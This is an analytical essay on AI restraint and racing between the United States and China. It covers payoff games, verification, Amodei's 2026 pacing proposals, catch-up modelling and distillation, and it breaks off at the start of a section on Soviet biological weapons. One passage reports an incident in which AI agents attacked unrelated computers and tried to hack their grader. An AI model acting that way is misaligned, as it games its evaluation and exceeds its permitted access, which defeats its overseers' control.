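# The risks of global AI governance that depends on an authoritarian state leading in AI

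## The problem and its main concepts

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. As these systems have grown more powerful, many researchers and several heads of AI companies have called for international rules on them, from tests before release to a temporary halt in development. If one state follows such rules and its rival does not, the rival keeps improving its AI, and the complying state may fall behind as a result.

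The worry is greater when the rival is authoritarian, which here means a state without competitive elections, independent courts or a free press able to expose the government. China fits that description and is the only country besides the United States whose companies build AI near the frontier. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours, in *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026), describes the usual worry that if the United States slowed down and China did not, an authoritarian government could be the one to build the most powerful technology in history. Reddy (2026), in *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, observes that competition prevents companies, as well as countries, from slowing down.

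Restraint means deliberately developing AI more slowly than one could, and it is unilateral when the rival does not do the same. It can take the form of pacing, which slows the growth of AI capability without stopping it, or a pause, which temporarily halts the work that makes frontier AI more capable.

### An authoritarian follower and an authoritarian leader

Public debate often runs together two situations that call for different policies.

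If the authoritarian state is the follower, the danger is that a democracy restrains itself and loses its lead. The lead is the number of months since the democracy reached the capability that the follower has now. The democracy can still do a good deal alone, because its lead gives it some time. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, says in a passage quoted at the start of Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (2026) that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to start slowing down and got no clear answer.

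If an authoritarian state leads in AI, restraint by democracies does little to limit the most capable systems, because the authoritarian state has them. Any effective rule needs that state's consent, which it may see little reason to give. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that a state has no incentive to let others monitor its AI if it expects a large lead to bring a lasting and decisive advantage, even if the trailing state would welcome monitoring. This applies to any leading state, including the United States, which leads at present.

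As of December 2026, China is behind in AI, by an estimated six to seven months according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* An argument that holds while China is behind may fail if China takes the lead. Distrust of Beijing gives a democracy that is ahead a reason to guard its lead. A democracy that had fallen behind would distrust Beijing just as much, but it would need an agreement more and have less to offer in return.

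### Racing and restraint as a game

Game theorists represent the choice as a table of payoffs. Two states each decide once whether to race or restrain themselves, without seeing the other's decision. Each state's payoff depends on both decisions, and higher numbers are better.

| What happens | Payoff to this state in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff to this state in an assurance game |
|---|---|---|
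| Both restrain themselves | 10 | 10 |
| This state races, the rival restrains itself | 11 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| This state restrains itself, the rival races | 0 | 0 |

The numbers for the assurance game come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which calls it a trust dilemma. The prisoner's dilemma column differs only in the payoff from racing alone.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing has a payoff of 11 and restraint 10. If the rival races, racing has a payoff of 1 and restraint 0. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although both could have had 10 by holding back. In the assurance game, a state does better by racing only if its rival races. If the rival holds back, restraint has a payoff of 10 and racing only 2, so each state holds back if it is confident enough that the other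 will too.

How confident a state must be that its rival will hold back depends on the payoffs. If the chance that the rival holds back is *p*, restraint is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better once *p* exceeds one in nine, or about 11 per cent. If the payoff from racing alone rises from 2 to 9, the game is still an assurance game, but restraint is better only when *p* exceeds 50 per cent. If that payoff rises to 11, racing is better whatever the value of *p*. Much of the dispute over whether an AI race is avoidable is about how much a state would gain by racing alone.

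Katzke and Futerman argue that a state would gain little by winning the race to superintelligence alone, even on the assumptions used to justify racing. The case for racing rests on the assumption that superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. But if that is true, a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres. Such an advantage would also require a sudden jump in capability, which is when developers are most likely to lose control of the system. And the few people in command of it could dominate their own country as well as others, undermining the democracy that the race was meant to defend.

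The argument persuades only governments that take those dangers seriously, and sometimes it fails to persuade even them. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a state sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back. If the state considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds. The two governments may also have different preferences. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the leader prefers to pause but no reassurance from it would help, because the follower prefers to race.

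Even a true assurance game can end badly, though scholars disagree about how easily. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, uses Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Every hunter prefers venison to rabbit, but one who will starve without a meal today may still chase a rabbit, even if he trusts his companions, because he would die if he were wrong about them. Between states, promises are also less reliable because leaders change. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, finds it implausible that two states would fail to settle such a game by talking if coordination were their only problem. A 1903 British army memorandum cited by Jervis suggests how they might fail. It ranked the outcomes of building railways near the Persian-Afghan border if Britain built, if Russia built, and if both built, but it left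 out the possibility that neither would.

Repetition can make cooperation possible in a prisoner's dilemma because a state that cheats today can expect punishment tomorrow. Fearon describes an exception in which two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, which would leave the victim unable to retaliate. AI resembles this case only if it can bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. If it cannot, a cheated state can recover and respond, and in Jervis's account a state that can withstand being cheated can wait to see what its rival does before it decides. A long lead gives the leader that kind of margin but leaves the follower without it, so the follower may find an agreement reckless even if the leader considers it safe.

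### Promises and shifts in power

Even if both states want the same deal and each knows the other does, the deal can still fail if both foresee that one of them will later gain by breaking it. Fearon named this the commitment problem. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that several apparently different versions of it share one cause, a large and rapid shift in power.

In an example with invented numbers, two states share something worth 100 a year, such as influence over a region. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of its value and give the rest to the winner. Today the stronger state would have a 70 per cent chance of winning, so fighting is worth 56 a year to it (70 per cent of the remaining 80) and 24 to the weaker state. Both would do better with a peaceful split that gives 60 to the stronger state and 40 to the weaker one.

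If both states know that the odds will reverse next year, the state that is strong today will fight now. From next year on, the rising state can expect 56 a year from a war and will accept no less in peace. That leaves at most 44 a year for today's stronger state, which can secure 56 a year by fighting now. A permanent split of 60 to 40 in its favor would still leave both better off than war, and the rising state would gladly promise one. But nobody would believe the promise, because in a year the rising state will do better by breaking it. The rising state also can't buy off its rival in advance. Even if it hands over the whole 100 in the first year, its rival gets only 44 more than war would bring that year, which makes up for the later loss of 12 a year for less than four years.

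For states that care enough about the future, Powell's condition for the breakdown is short:

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

Here Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the prize that war destroys. In the example, the left side is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is more than 0.2. If the odds had moved by only 20 points, the left side would have been 0.16 and the deal would have held. Speed also matters, because Powell's general result compares the shift within a single period with what both sides together save by not fighting. A change that would break an agreement if it came all at once may not break it if it comes slowly.

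The fight need not involve violence. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) treats invasion, sanctions and counter-arming as equivalent here because each is a costly way to keep a rival from gaining power. An AI race is another. If the leader holds back while an authoritarian follower catches up, the leader is the declining state in the example. It may believe that the follower sincerely intends to stop once they are level, yet doubt that the follower will still want to stop when it gets there. If the leader instead presses on towards superintelligence, the follower is the declining state, and its decline could be much steeper. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues on these grounds that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war when one state approaches superintelligence.

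This reasoning applies whether or not either state is a dictatorship. In Fearon's model, the two states understand each other's motives perfectly, and their distrust comes from the situation. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later more than it fears an attack. A democracy's promise not to exploit a decisive strategic advantage is open to the same doubt as an authoritarian state's promise to stop at parity. Fearon mentions that a rising state can address this problem by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength. For AI, the obvious source to limit is compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems), because a government could shut some of it down where others can see.

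The security dilemma is an older idea, and it depends on uncertainty about motives. Jervis defines it as the problem that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping lanes, but the same navy could seize German trade and colonies in any quarrel, whatever Britain intended. Something similar may be happening with AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China does not obviously talk or behave in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, but warns that it may feel compelled to try if the story of a race takes hold. Even a civilian product can alarm a rival. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), when Google DeepMind built AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, Chinese military researchers linked its abilities to those of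 the United States more broadly. The paper argues for American restraint because of this kind of reaction. The restraint is meant to benefit the United States, and any relief for its adversaries is incidental.

### Why inspection is hard to accept

Verification, the means by which each party checks that the other complies, seems to solve these problems. A state is less tempted to attempt a breakout, a secret or sudden advance that an agreement forbids, if the other side will notice it within the response window. This is the time in which the other side can still respond before the breakout gives the violator an advantage. Coe and Vaynman go further than most, arguing that weapons programmes are not inherently hard to observe because a state can always open its territory to inspectors. In their model, if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides would always reach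 a deal, even where cheating was quick and the response slow. This is because cheating in full view would leave the other side no worse off than having no deal.

Real inspection reveals more than that, so a deal must let inspectors see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that their government would rather use the information than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this tension the transparency–security trade-off. The commitment problem returns here because the inspecting state cannot credibly promise to ignore what it has learned.

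Iraq after the Gulf War is a stark example of how weapons inspections can threaten a ruler's own safety. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. They needed to enter his palaces, which were large enough to hide forbidden work, but he also lived there, and the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. American officials took the obstruction as proof that he was still hiding weapons programmes, and this mistake contributed to the 2003 war.

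Between the two world wars, the same trade-off determined which weapons the great powers could agree to limit. The Washington and London naval treaties capped large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build in an open yard and spies could count the hulls. The powers reached no such agreement on aircraft, because a factory for civil planes could switch to bombers and only inspectors could have detected the change. Inspectors had done so in defeated Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, but Britain refused inspections at home. Its Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how depleted Britain's stocks of war material were, and that France would then stop believing in British protection.

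The same right to inspect is riskier for an authoritarian state than for an open one. Newspapers in an open country have already published much of what an inspector might learn, whereas in a closed country the visit can expose military weakness, corruption or dissent within the army. The open state also needs the inspection more, because it can learn less about the closed state by other means. This is the usual form of asymmetric trust, in which the parties differ in how much they can observe about each other and how far they can believe each other.

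It is unclear whether AI is more like a battleship, which has an obvious military purpose, or an aircraft factory, which can make civilian or military planes. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) bases the answer on two properties of a technology: how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is built into the economy and the armed forces. A large cluster of AI chips is easy to see, but it is harder to tell what is running on it. Daley points out that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, and that an inspector who checks a training run could also learn how fast a state can mobilise its compute and where the bottlenecks are. Inspectors who discover a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model are also too late to respond.

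Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because they expect a superintelligence project to be separate from ordinary AI and housed in the largest data centres, where inspectors could monitor it without seeing much else. They concede that the separation would weaken if developers could spread training over many sites or use far less compute. It already looks doubtful because the companies closest to the frontier sell general-purpose models to the public and also work with the military. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that four of them, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, won American military awards with a ceiling of 200 million dollars. Daley's mixed cluster seems to describe frontier AI in 2026 better.

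The Cold War is the fullest record of a democracy and a closed, authoritarian rival trying to restrain each other, and three of its agreements differ in ways that bear on AI. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no standing inspection system. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 rested on parallel promises that either side could withdraw. The 1987 INF Treaty, which abolished the two countries' land-based intermediate-range missiles, allowed on-site inspections and required the Soviet Union to destroy more missiles than the United States. AI is also a consumer product, unlike any of these weapons, so the comparison is loose. For each agreement, we can ask who led, what each side could see of the other, what a side could gain by cheating, and what happened.

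## Slowing American AI while China continues

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that American AI companies begin to slow down before China has agreed to do the same. The debate that followed is about unilateral restraint by a democracy that is ahead of an authoritarian state in AI.

### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. First, AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, in an incident at OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents attacked computers unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded it. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak for researchers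 to learn much from them about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. In the first, frontier companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so they would need a waiver. In the third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause.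 Amodei considers a global pause unlikely, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

The first two steps can go ahead without China, but only as far as the American lead allows, so Amodei wants that lead to be as large as possible. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei wants Washington to block sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also wants companies to guard their models against theft and the government to crack down on distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

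Amodei argues that every month added to the lead gives American companies another month to work on safety. A wide lead might also help in negotiations, because a rival that expects to overtake soon has little reason to accept limits. An earlier Anthropic policy paper makes a similar case, describing the present task as largely to avoid wasting an advantage that democracies already have. But the same lead can make an agreement look reckless to the country that is behind.

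On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into proposals for American law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls for compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and two limits on the pace of development. The first is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which would keep a newly trained model from helping to build its successors for 60 to 90 days, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). The second would make companies meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

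Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and now waits 14 days before using new frontier models in research on future ones. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would seem to set companies back more, since it would apply to every new model, but they could keep doing research with their older models in the meantime.

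The November essay also makes the link with export controls more explicit. Amodei argues that the United States can have "the best of both worlds" if it regulates its own companies while holding China back. The National names three bills he wants Congress to pass to hold China back: the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act.

### Objections from Washington, from sceptics and from Beijing

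Two days after the September essay appeared, President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* quotes him as wanting to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, nothing else would matter.

The serious argument behind these remarks is that if AI brings a decisive strategic advantage, falling behind once may be irreversible, whereas the safety gained from a few months' delay is uncertain. American restraint also does nothing to make Chinese developers more careful. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argues that Chinese projects would run the risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and could dominate democracies militarily if they got away with it. A slowdown might therefore put a reckless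 developer in front. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks put the American lead at only six to nine months, so "every month counts", as 80,000 Hours quotes him.

If Chinese AI progress depends on American progress, slowing American AI would slow Chinese AI too. China would then gain less than a month from each month of American delay, whereas the argument against slowing down depends on China gaining a full month.

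Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", because Amodei never says what China would lead in, by how much or for how long. He argues that a better benchmark score doesn't produce drones, since somebody still has to mine the minerals, build the factories and train the units that fly them. A lead would matter if it gave China a specific advantage, such as software that could attack American infrastructure and that American systems could neither detect nor stop. Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning in his writing on safety that AI may escape human control, while assuming in his writing on China that the same AI would obey the state.

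Bauschard's point is strongest against the claim about drones and conquest, where factories and logistics could well matter more than a few months' difference between models. It is weaker for cyberattacks, which need no factories. The effects of a Chinese lead are a larger question, but they matter here because the less harm a temporary lead could do, the less a democracy risks by slowing down. Bauschard also shares the fear that an overwhelming American lead could provoke China to act before it is too late.

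Chinese commentators object to China being asked to cooperate with a plan to hold it back. *Targeting China's AI*, a commentary in the state-backed Global Times, uses the phrase "Cold War playbook". China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology policy observer quoted by Stan, points out that Amodei accepts the eventual need for Chinese cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, notes that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that *China Daily* compared the proposed coordination among American companies to a club that writes its membership rules before drawing up the guest list.

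Much of this is propaganda, and the ministry treated one businessman's essay as American policy. Still, the complaint about the order of Amodei's proposals is hard to answer. He wants China to fall further behind now and accept limits later, and he offers it little in return beyond a safer world. The complaint has become stronger since September, because Washington has tightened the restrictions on China that Amodei asked for, but the president has dismissed the slowdown that was supposed to justify them.

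Some critics think the plan is too timid. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi believes the American lead is large enough to make China a weak objection to slowing down, and wants Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

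### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. The gap has been as short as four months and as long as 14. Epoch measures the gap on an index that combines many benchmarks.

The estimate dates models by their public release, which probably makes the American lead look shorter than it is. ChinaTalk explains that Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their most capable models for months, while Chinese companies seem to rush theirs out. It guesses that this hides about two months of the lead, which would make the true lead about nine months.

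Other estimates are similar but differ on the trend. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind the closed frontier models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV. A joint American and British government assessment put Kimi K3, then probably the most capable Chinese model, about six months behind in cyber capabilities, as Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations. By November the gap seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that it could reach nine months, and reports that the best American model scored 65 on one widely used index and the best Chinese model 47.

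If American companies slowed down by seven months because that is the average lead, they would fall behind whenever the actual lead was four. A rule that slows them by a fixed number of months would require a much better measurement of the lead than anyone has.

All these figures describe the past. The catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped, is more useful to a government deciding whether to slow down. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that analysts rarely give it because it is a forecast that depends on assumptions about compute, talent and how much AI itself speeds up research. The catch-up time equals these past figures only if the follower would keep up its present speed without a leader ahead of it. That depends on diffusion, the part of the follower's progress that comes from the leader's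 work.

### How much of China's progress comes from American work

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that distillation shortens China's lag behind the United States in AI by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk sets out the institute's reasoning. The top American companies have access to about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how AI capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The observed lead is only about half as long, so something must be helping the Chinese companies. The institute bases its estimate of distillation's contribution on evidence that includes DeepSeek's own experiments with the technique.

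Distillation works because copying a skill takes less compute than discovering it. American companies now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related methods, in which a model tries many ways of solving a problem and learns from those that succeed. A rival can skip much of this by training its model on the answers of a model that has already learned. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that at DeepSeek, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model. Copying between companies happens on a larger scale. Anthropic says that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

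The weakest part of the estimate is the conversion of compute into time. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025) used a rate of one to two years for ten times the compute, which would make a sixteenfold advantage worth 14 to 29 months. If 29 months were right, Chinese companies would be making up far more than 6.5 months, or using their chips far better than American companies do.

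ChinaTalk doubts the second explanation, since companies with more chips can run more experiments and can usually hire the best researchers. It suspects that the true benefit exceeds 6.5 months because distillation is only one channel. Chinese companies can buy specialised training data months later at a much lower price, and they can copy methods that others have already paid to test. Researchers also change jobs, gossip, and rebuild what they have read about. Epoch AI mentions a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

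Qian examines other commonly cited advantages that might let China pull ahead if the United States slowed down, and finds them weak. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips that Chinese companies lack.

### Holding models back and cutting compute

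How much of the lead a slowdown costs depends on how the companies slow down. ChinaTalk compares two ways.

In one kind of slowdown, American companies keep building at full speed but wait longer before releasing each model. If they waited an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer for new models to distil. The real gap between American and Chinese models would probably hold and might even widen. But Epoch dates models by release, so the measured gap would shrink at first, and politicians could easily mistake this for China catching up.

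Delaying a model's release gives evaluators time to find dangerous uses before the public gets it, but does not slow AI development, since capabilities keep growing inside the company. A delay also does little about the two dangers that persuaded Amodei to call for a slowdown, recursive self-improvement and a runaway swarm, because both can begin before a model is released.

The other way is to restrict the companies' inputs, for example by limiting their compute or their use of AI in AI research. This slows capability and shrinks the lead, but by less than one might expect. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so losing half the compute sets a company back by one doubling. By the Institute for Progress's conversion, an eightfold American compute advantage would be worth about ten months, compared with 13 for a sixteenfold one. If distillation kept recovering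 half of the gap for China, the lead would settle near five months. If it still recovered the full 6.5 months, a little over three would remain. ChinaTalk concludes that such restrictions would use up a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

The economist Li Gan has worked out how catch-up time depends on diffusion. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount of capability each month, *a*. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month, δ. If the gap is *G* when the leader halts, it begins to shrink at a rate of *a* + δ*G*. Diffusion then fades, because the closer the follower gets, the less there is left to copy. After *t* months the remaining gap is (*G* + *a*/δ)e^(−δ*t*) − *a*/δ. Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

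T\* = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

The lead itself is easier to work out. Before the halt the follower was keeping pace, so both countries were moving at *a* + δ*G* a month, and the lead was *G*/(*a* + δ*G*) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the lead leaves an expression with only one unknown, *u* = δ*G*/*a*, which is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt:

T\* / lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

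Without diffusion, this ratio is 1, and a six-month lead gives six months. The ratio rises as the follower depends more on the leader.

Gan's main example has a follower six months behind that would need twelve months to catch up. The ratio is then 2, which requires *u* to be about 3.9. For every unit of progress from its own research, the follower gets 3.9 from diffusion, so diffusion supplies 3.9/4.9, or about 80 per cent, of its progress. The same numbers imply that diffusion closes about 13 per cent of the gap each month. After the halt, the follower would close a little over two thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. With only its own research, it would need about two and a half years.

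That the United States could stop for a year before China caught up is an assumption of the calculation, not a result. Gan took the twelve months, and a lead of four to eight months, from the judgment of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and used the formula to calculate how much diffusion the two figures imply. The result is sensitive to the lead. With a catch-up time of twelve months, diffusion accounts for 94 per cent of the follower's progress if the lead is four months and 58 per cent if it is eight. With Epoch's figure of seven months, it would be about 70 per cent.

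The 80 per cent also measures something different from the Institute for Progress's estimate that distillation wins back half of a 13-month lead. The institute counts the months of accumulated lead won back through distillation alone, while Gan's figure is the share of the follower's speed at one moment that comes from every kind of diffusion. A company that copied a great deal two years ago and has since kept pace by its own efforts would have won back many months, yet diffusion would supply none of its progress today. The institute's half therefore can't simply be put into Gan's formula, but the formula's result does depend heavily on the share used. If diffusion supplied only 50 per cent of the follower's progress, a six-month lead would give a little over eight months of catch-up time instead of twelve.

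Few people propose a complete halt. In the same model, the follower never overtakes a leader that slows down but still advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. If the leader goes more slowly, the follower eventually overtakes it, unless the leader reaches the end of the race first. In the example, the follower's own research runs at about a fifth of the leader's full speed. The table applies Gan's formulas to that case.

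| Leader's speed, as a share of full speed | What happens to the gap | Catch-up time in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Stays the same | 12 months |
| 75% | Shrinks to 69% of its original size | just under 10 months |
| 50% | Shrinks to 37% | just under 7 months |
| 20% | Shrinks towards zero | close to zero |
| 10% | Closes after about 16 months | the follower is ahead |
| 0% | Closes after 12 months | the follower is ahead |

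A leader can therefore halve its speed and stay ahead indefinitely, which is much more room to slow down than Sacks's remark suggests. But slowing down reduces its margin for error. After a long period at half speed, it could stop for less than seven months in an emergency without losing its lead, down from twelve.

These rows assume that the follower's own research never speeds up, but in reality both countries' compute is growing and AI increasingly helps with research. Gan's fuller version allows for that. In it, a leader at full speed spends half its compute on capability research, and it could cut that share to just under one per cent without ever losing the lead. If it cut the share to half of one per cent, the follower could pass it after about 20 months. These figures assume that the follower's own research is weak. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months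 behind, would catch up in 4.4 months.

### Rules that make the leader safer and the world less safe

Staying ahead is only one purpose of a slowdown. Gan also models the chance of a catastrophe, such as a loss of control over AI, during the 18 months a leader at full speed would need to go from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, either country can cause the catastrophe. Safety research lowers the danger, and Gan assumes the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader.

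In this model, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80 per cent if both countries race. It falls to 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for twelve months and continues safety research. The starting level of risk is an assumption, and the drop depends on another, that whichever country finishes first ends the danger from both. Without that second assumption, even a 24-month pause by both countries leaves the risk at 79 per cent. A careful leader therefore reduces the risk substantially only if it can also stop a careless follower.

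Some domestic rules are worse than having none. Gan tests a ceiling on the risk a company may run in any month, and a delay before new models can take part in AI research. Both make a catastrophe less likely in the leading country but more likely in the world as a whole if the follower keeps racing. This happens because both rules slow the leader most in the second half of the climb in capability, which takes only the last three months at full speed but carries three quarters of the danger. The follower can then catch up at a high level of capability with much less knowledge of safety.

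The two rules closely resemble Amodei's safety thresholds and his wait of 60 to 90 days. The model depends too heavily on invented numbers to be grounds for rejecting those proposals, but it suggests that the leader should do most of its slowing early, while the follower is still far from the dangerous stage. This conflicts with Amodei's reason for not slowing down in 2023, which was that researchers learn too little about the dangers of strong AI models from studying weak ones. The best time to slow down would be after AI models have become worth studying and before they are close to the dangerous stage, but no one knows how long that period lasts.

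### Export controls as a way to keep the lead

In Gan's formula, a government can lengthen the catch-up time by weakening the follower's own research, as export controls on chips do, or by reducing diffusion, as measures against distillation and theft do.

The chip controls have greatly limited what China can make but have had less effect on what it can use. According to an analysis cited by Anthropic and reported by The Decoder, Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, will supply only four per cent as much computing capacity as America's Nvidia in 2026 and two per cent in 2027. But Chinese companies smuggle in American chips and rent them in other countries. The White House says that Kimi K3's developer trained it on banned American chips in Thailand. In the autumn the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting to Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware reports that China's Zhipu has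 allegedly had to postpone releases for lack of chips. DeepSeek is trying to switch to Huawei chips.

To counter distillation, the American companies have begun to hide their models' full reasoning and block suspicious customers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects them to find ways around the safeguards. ChinaTalk describes one possible way, a grey market in China that resells access to Claude, Anthropic's model, and sometimes sells the conversations as training data. Even when the reasoning is hidden, distillers can still see the actions a model takes when it writes and tests software, and those are valuable to copy. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil.

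If the measures do work, they may push Chinese companies to do more of their own research. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has forbidden its AI division to distil other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he reportedly did so partly because he feared the White House and partly because he thinks distillation can close the gap but will rarely let a company get ahead. In Gan's example, ending all diffusion would raise the catch-up time from 12 months to about 30. If the follower's own research then became twice as fast, the catch-up time would drop to about 15 months. The leader would still be better off than before, but its rival would no longer depend on it, and slowing down would do less to slow China.

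The New Indian Express reads the September essay as an example of the case Roussel and colleagues describe, in which the follower prefers to race. In their model, such a follower stops racing when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it is short of chips. The newspaper counts three paragraphs on chips in the essay and one sentence on sharing information with Beijing about AI incidents.

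## Soviet biological weapons after the 1972 ban

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whether or not the Soviet Union did. Over the next two decades the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, in breach of the 1972 treaty banning them, which it had signed. This is the clearest historical example of what critics of an American AI slowdown fear. The Soviet Union started out behind the United States and its scientists borrowed heavily from American research, but it took the lead after the United States stopped.

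### Nixon's decision and the convention

Soon after taking office, Nixon ordered the first full review of American policy on chemical and biological weapons in more than 15 years. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), he explained that nobody could reliably predict or control the effects of biological weapons, which might include global epidemics. His administration also doubted that they had much military use. The United States gave up little, because it kept its defensive research and could still answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. American and foreign reporters watched the army destroy its stocks, as Zilinskas (2016) recounts in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*.

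Britain had already proposed an international ban. Moscow opposed it at first but changed its position in 1971, and the two superpowers negotiated the final text of the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition, retention and transfer of biological weapons. But the negotiators removed on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Washington may have accepted such a weak treaty because it had already decided that biological weapons were hardly worth having.

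### The growth of the Soviet programme

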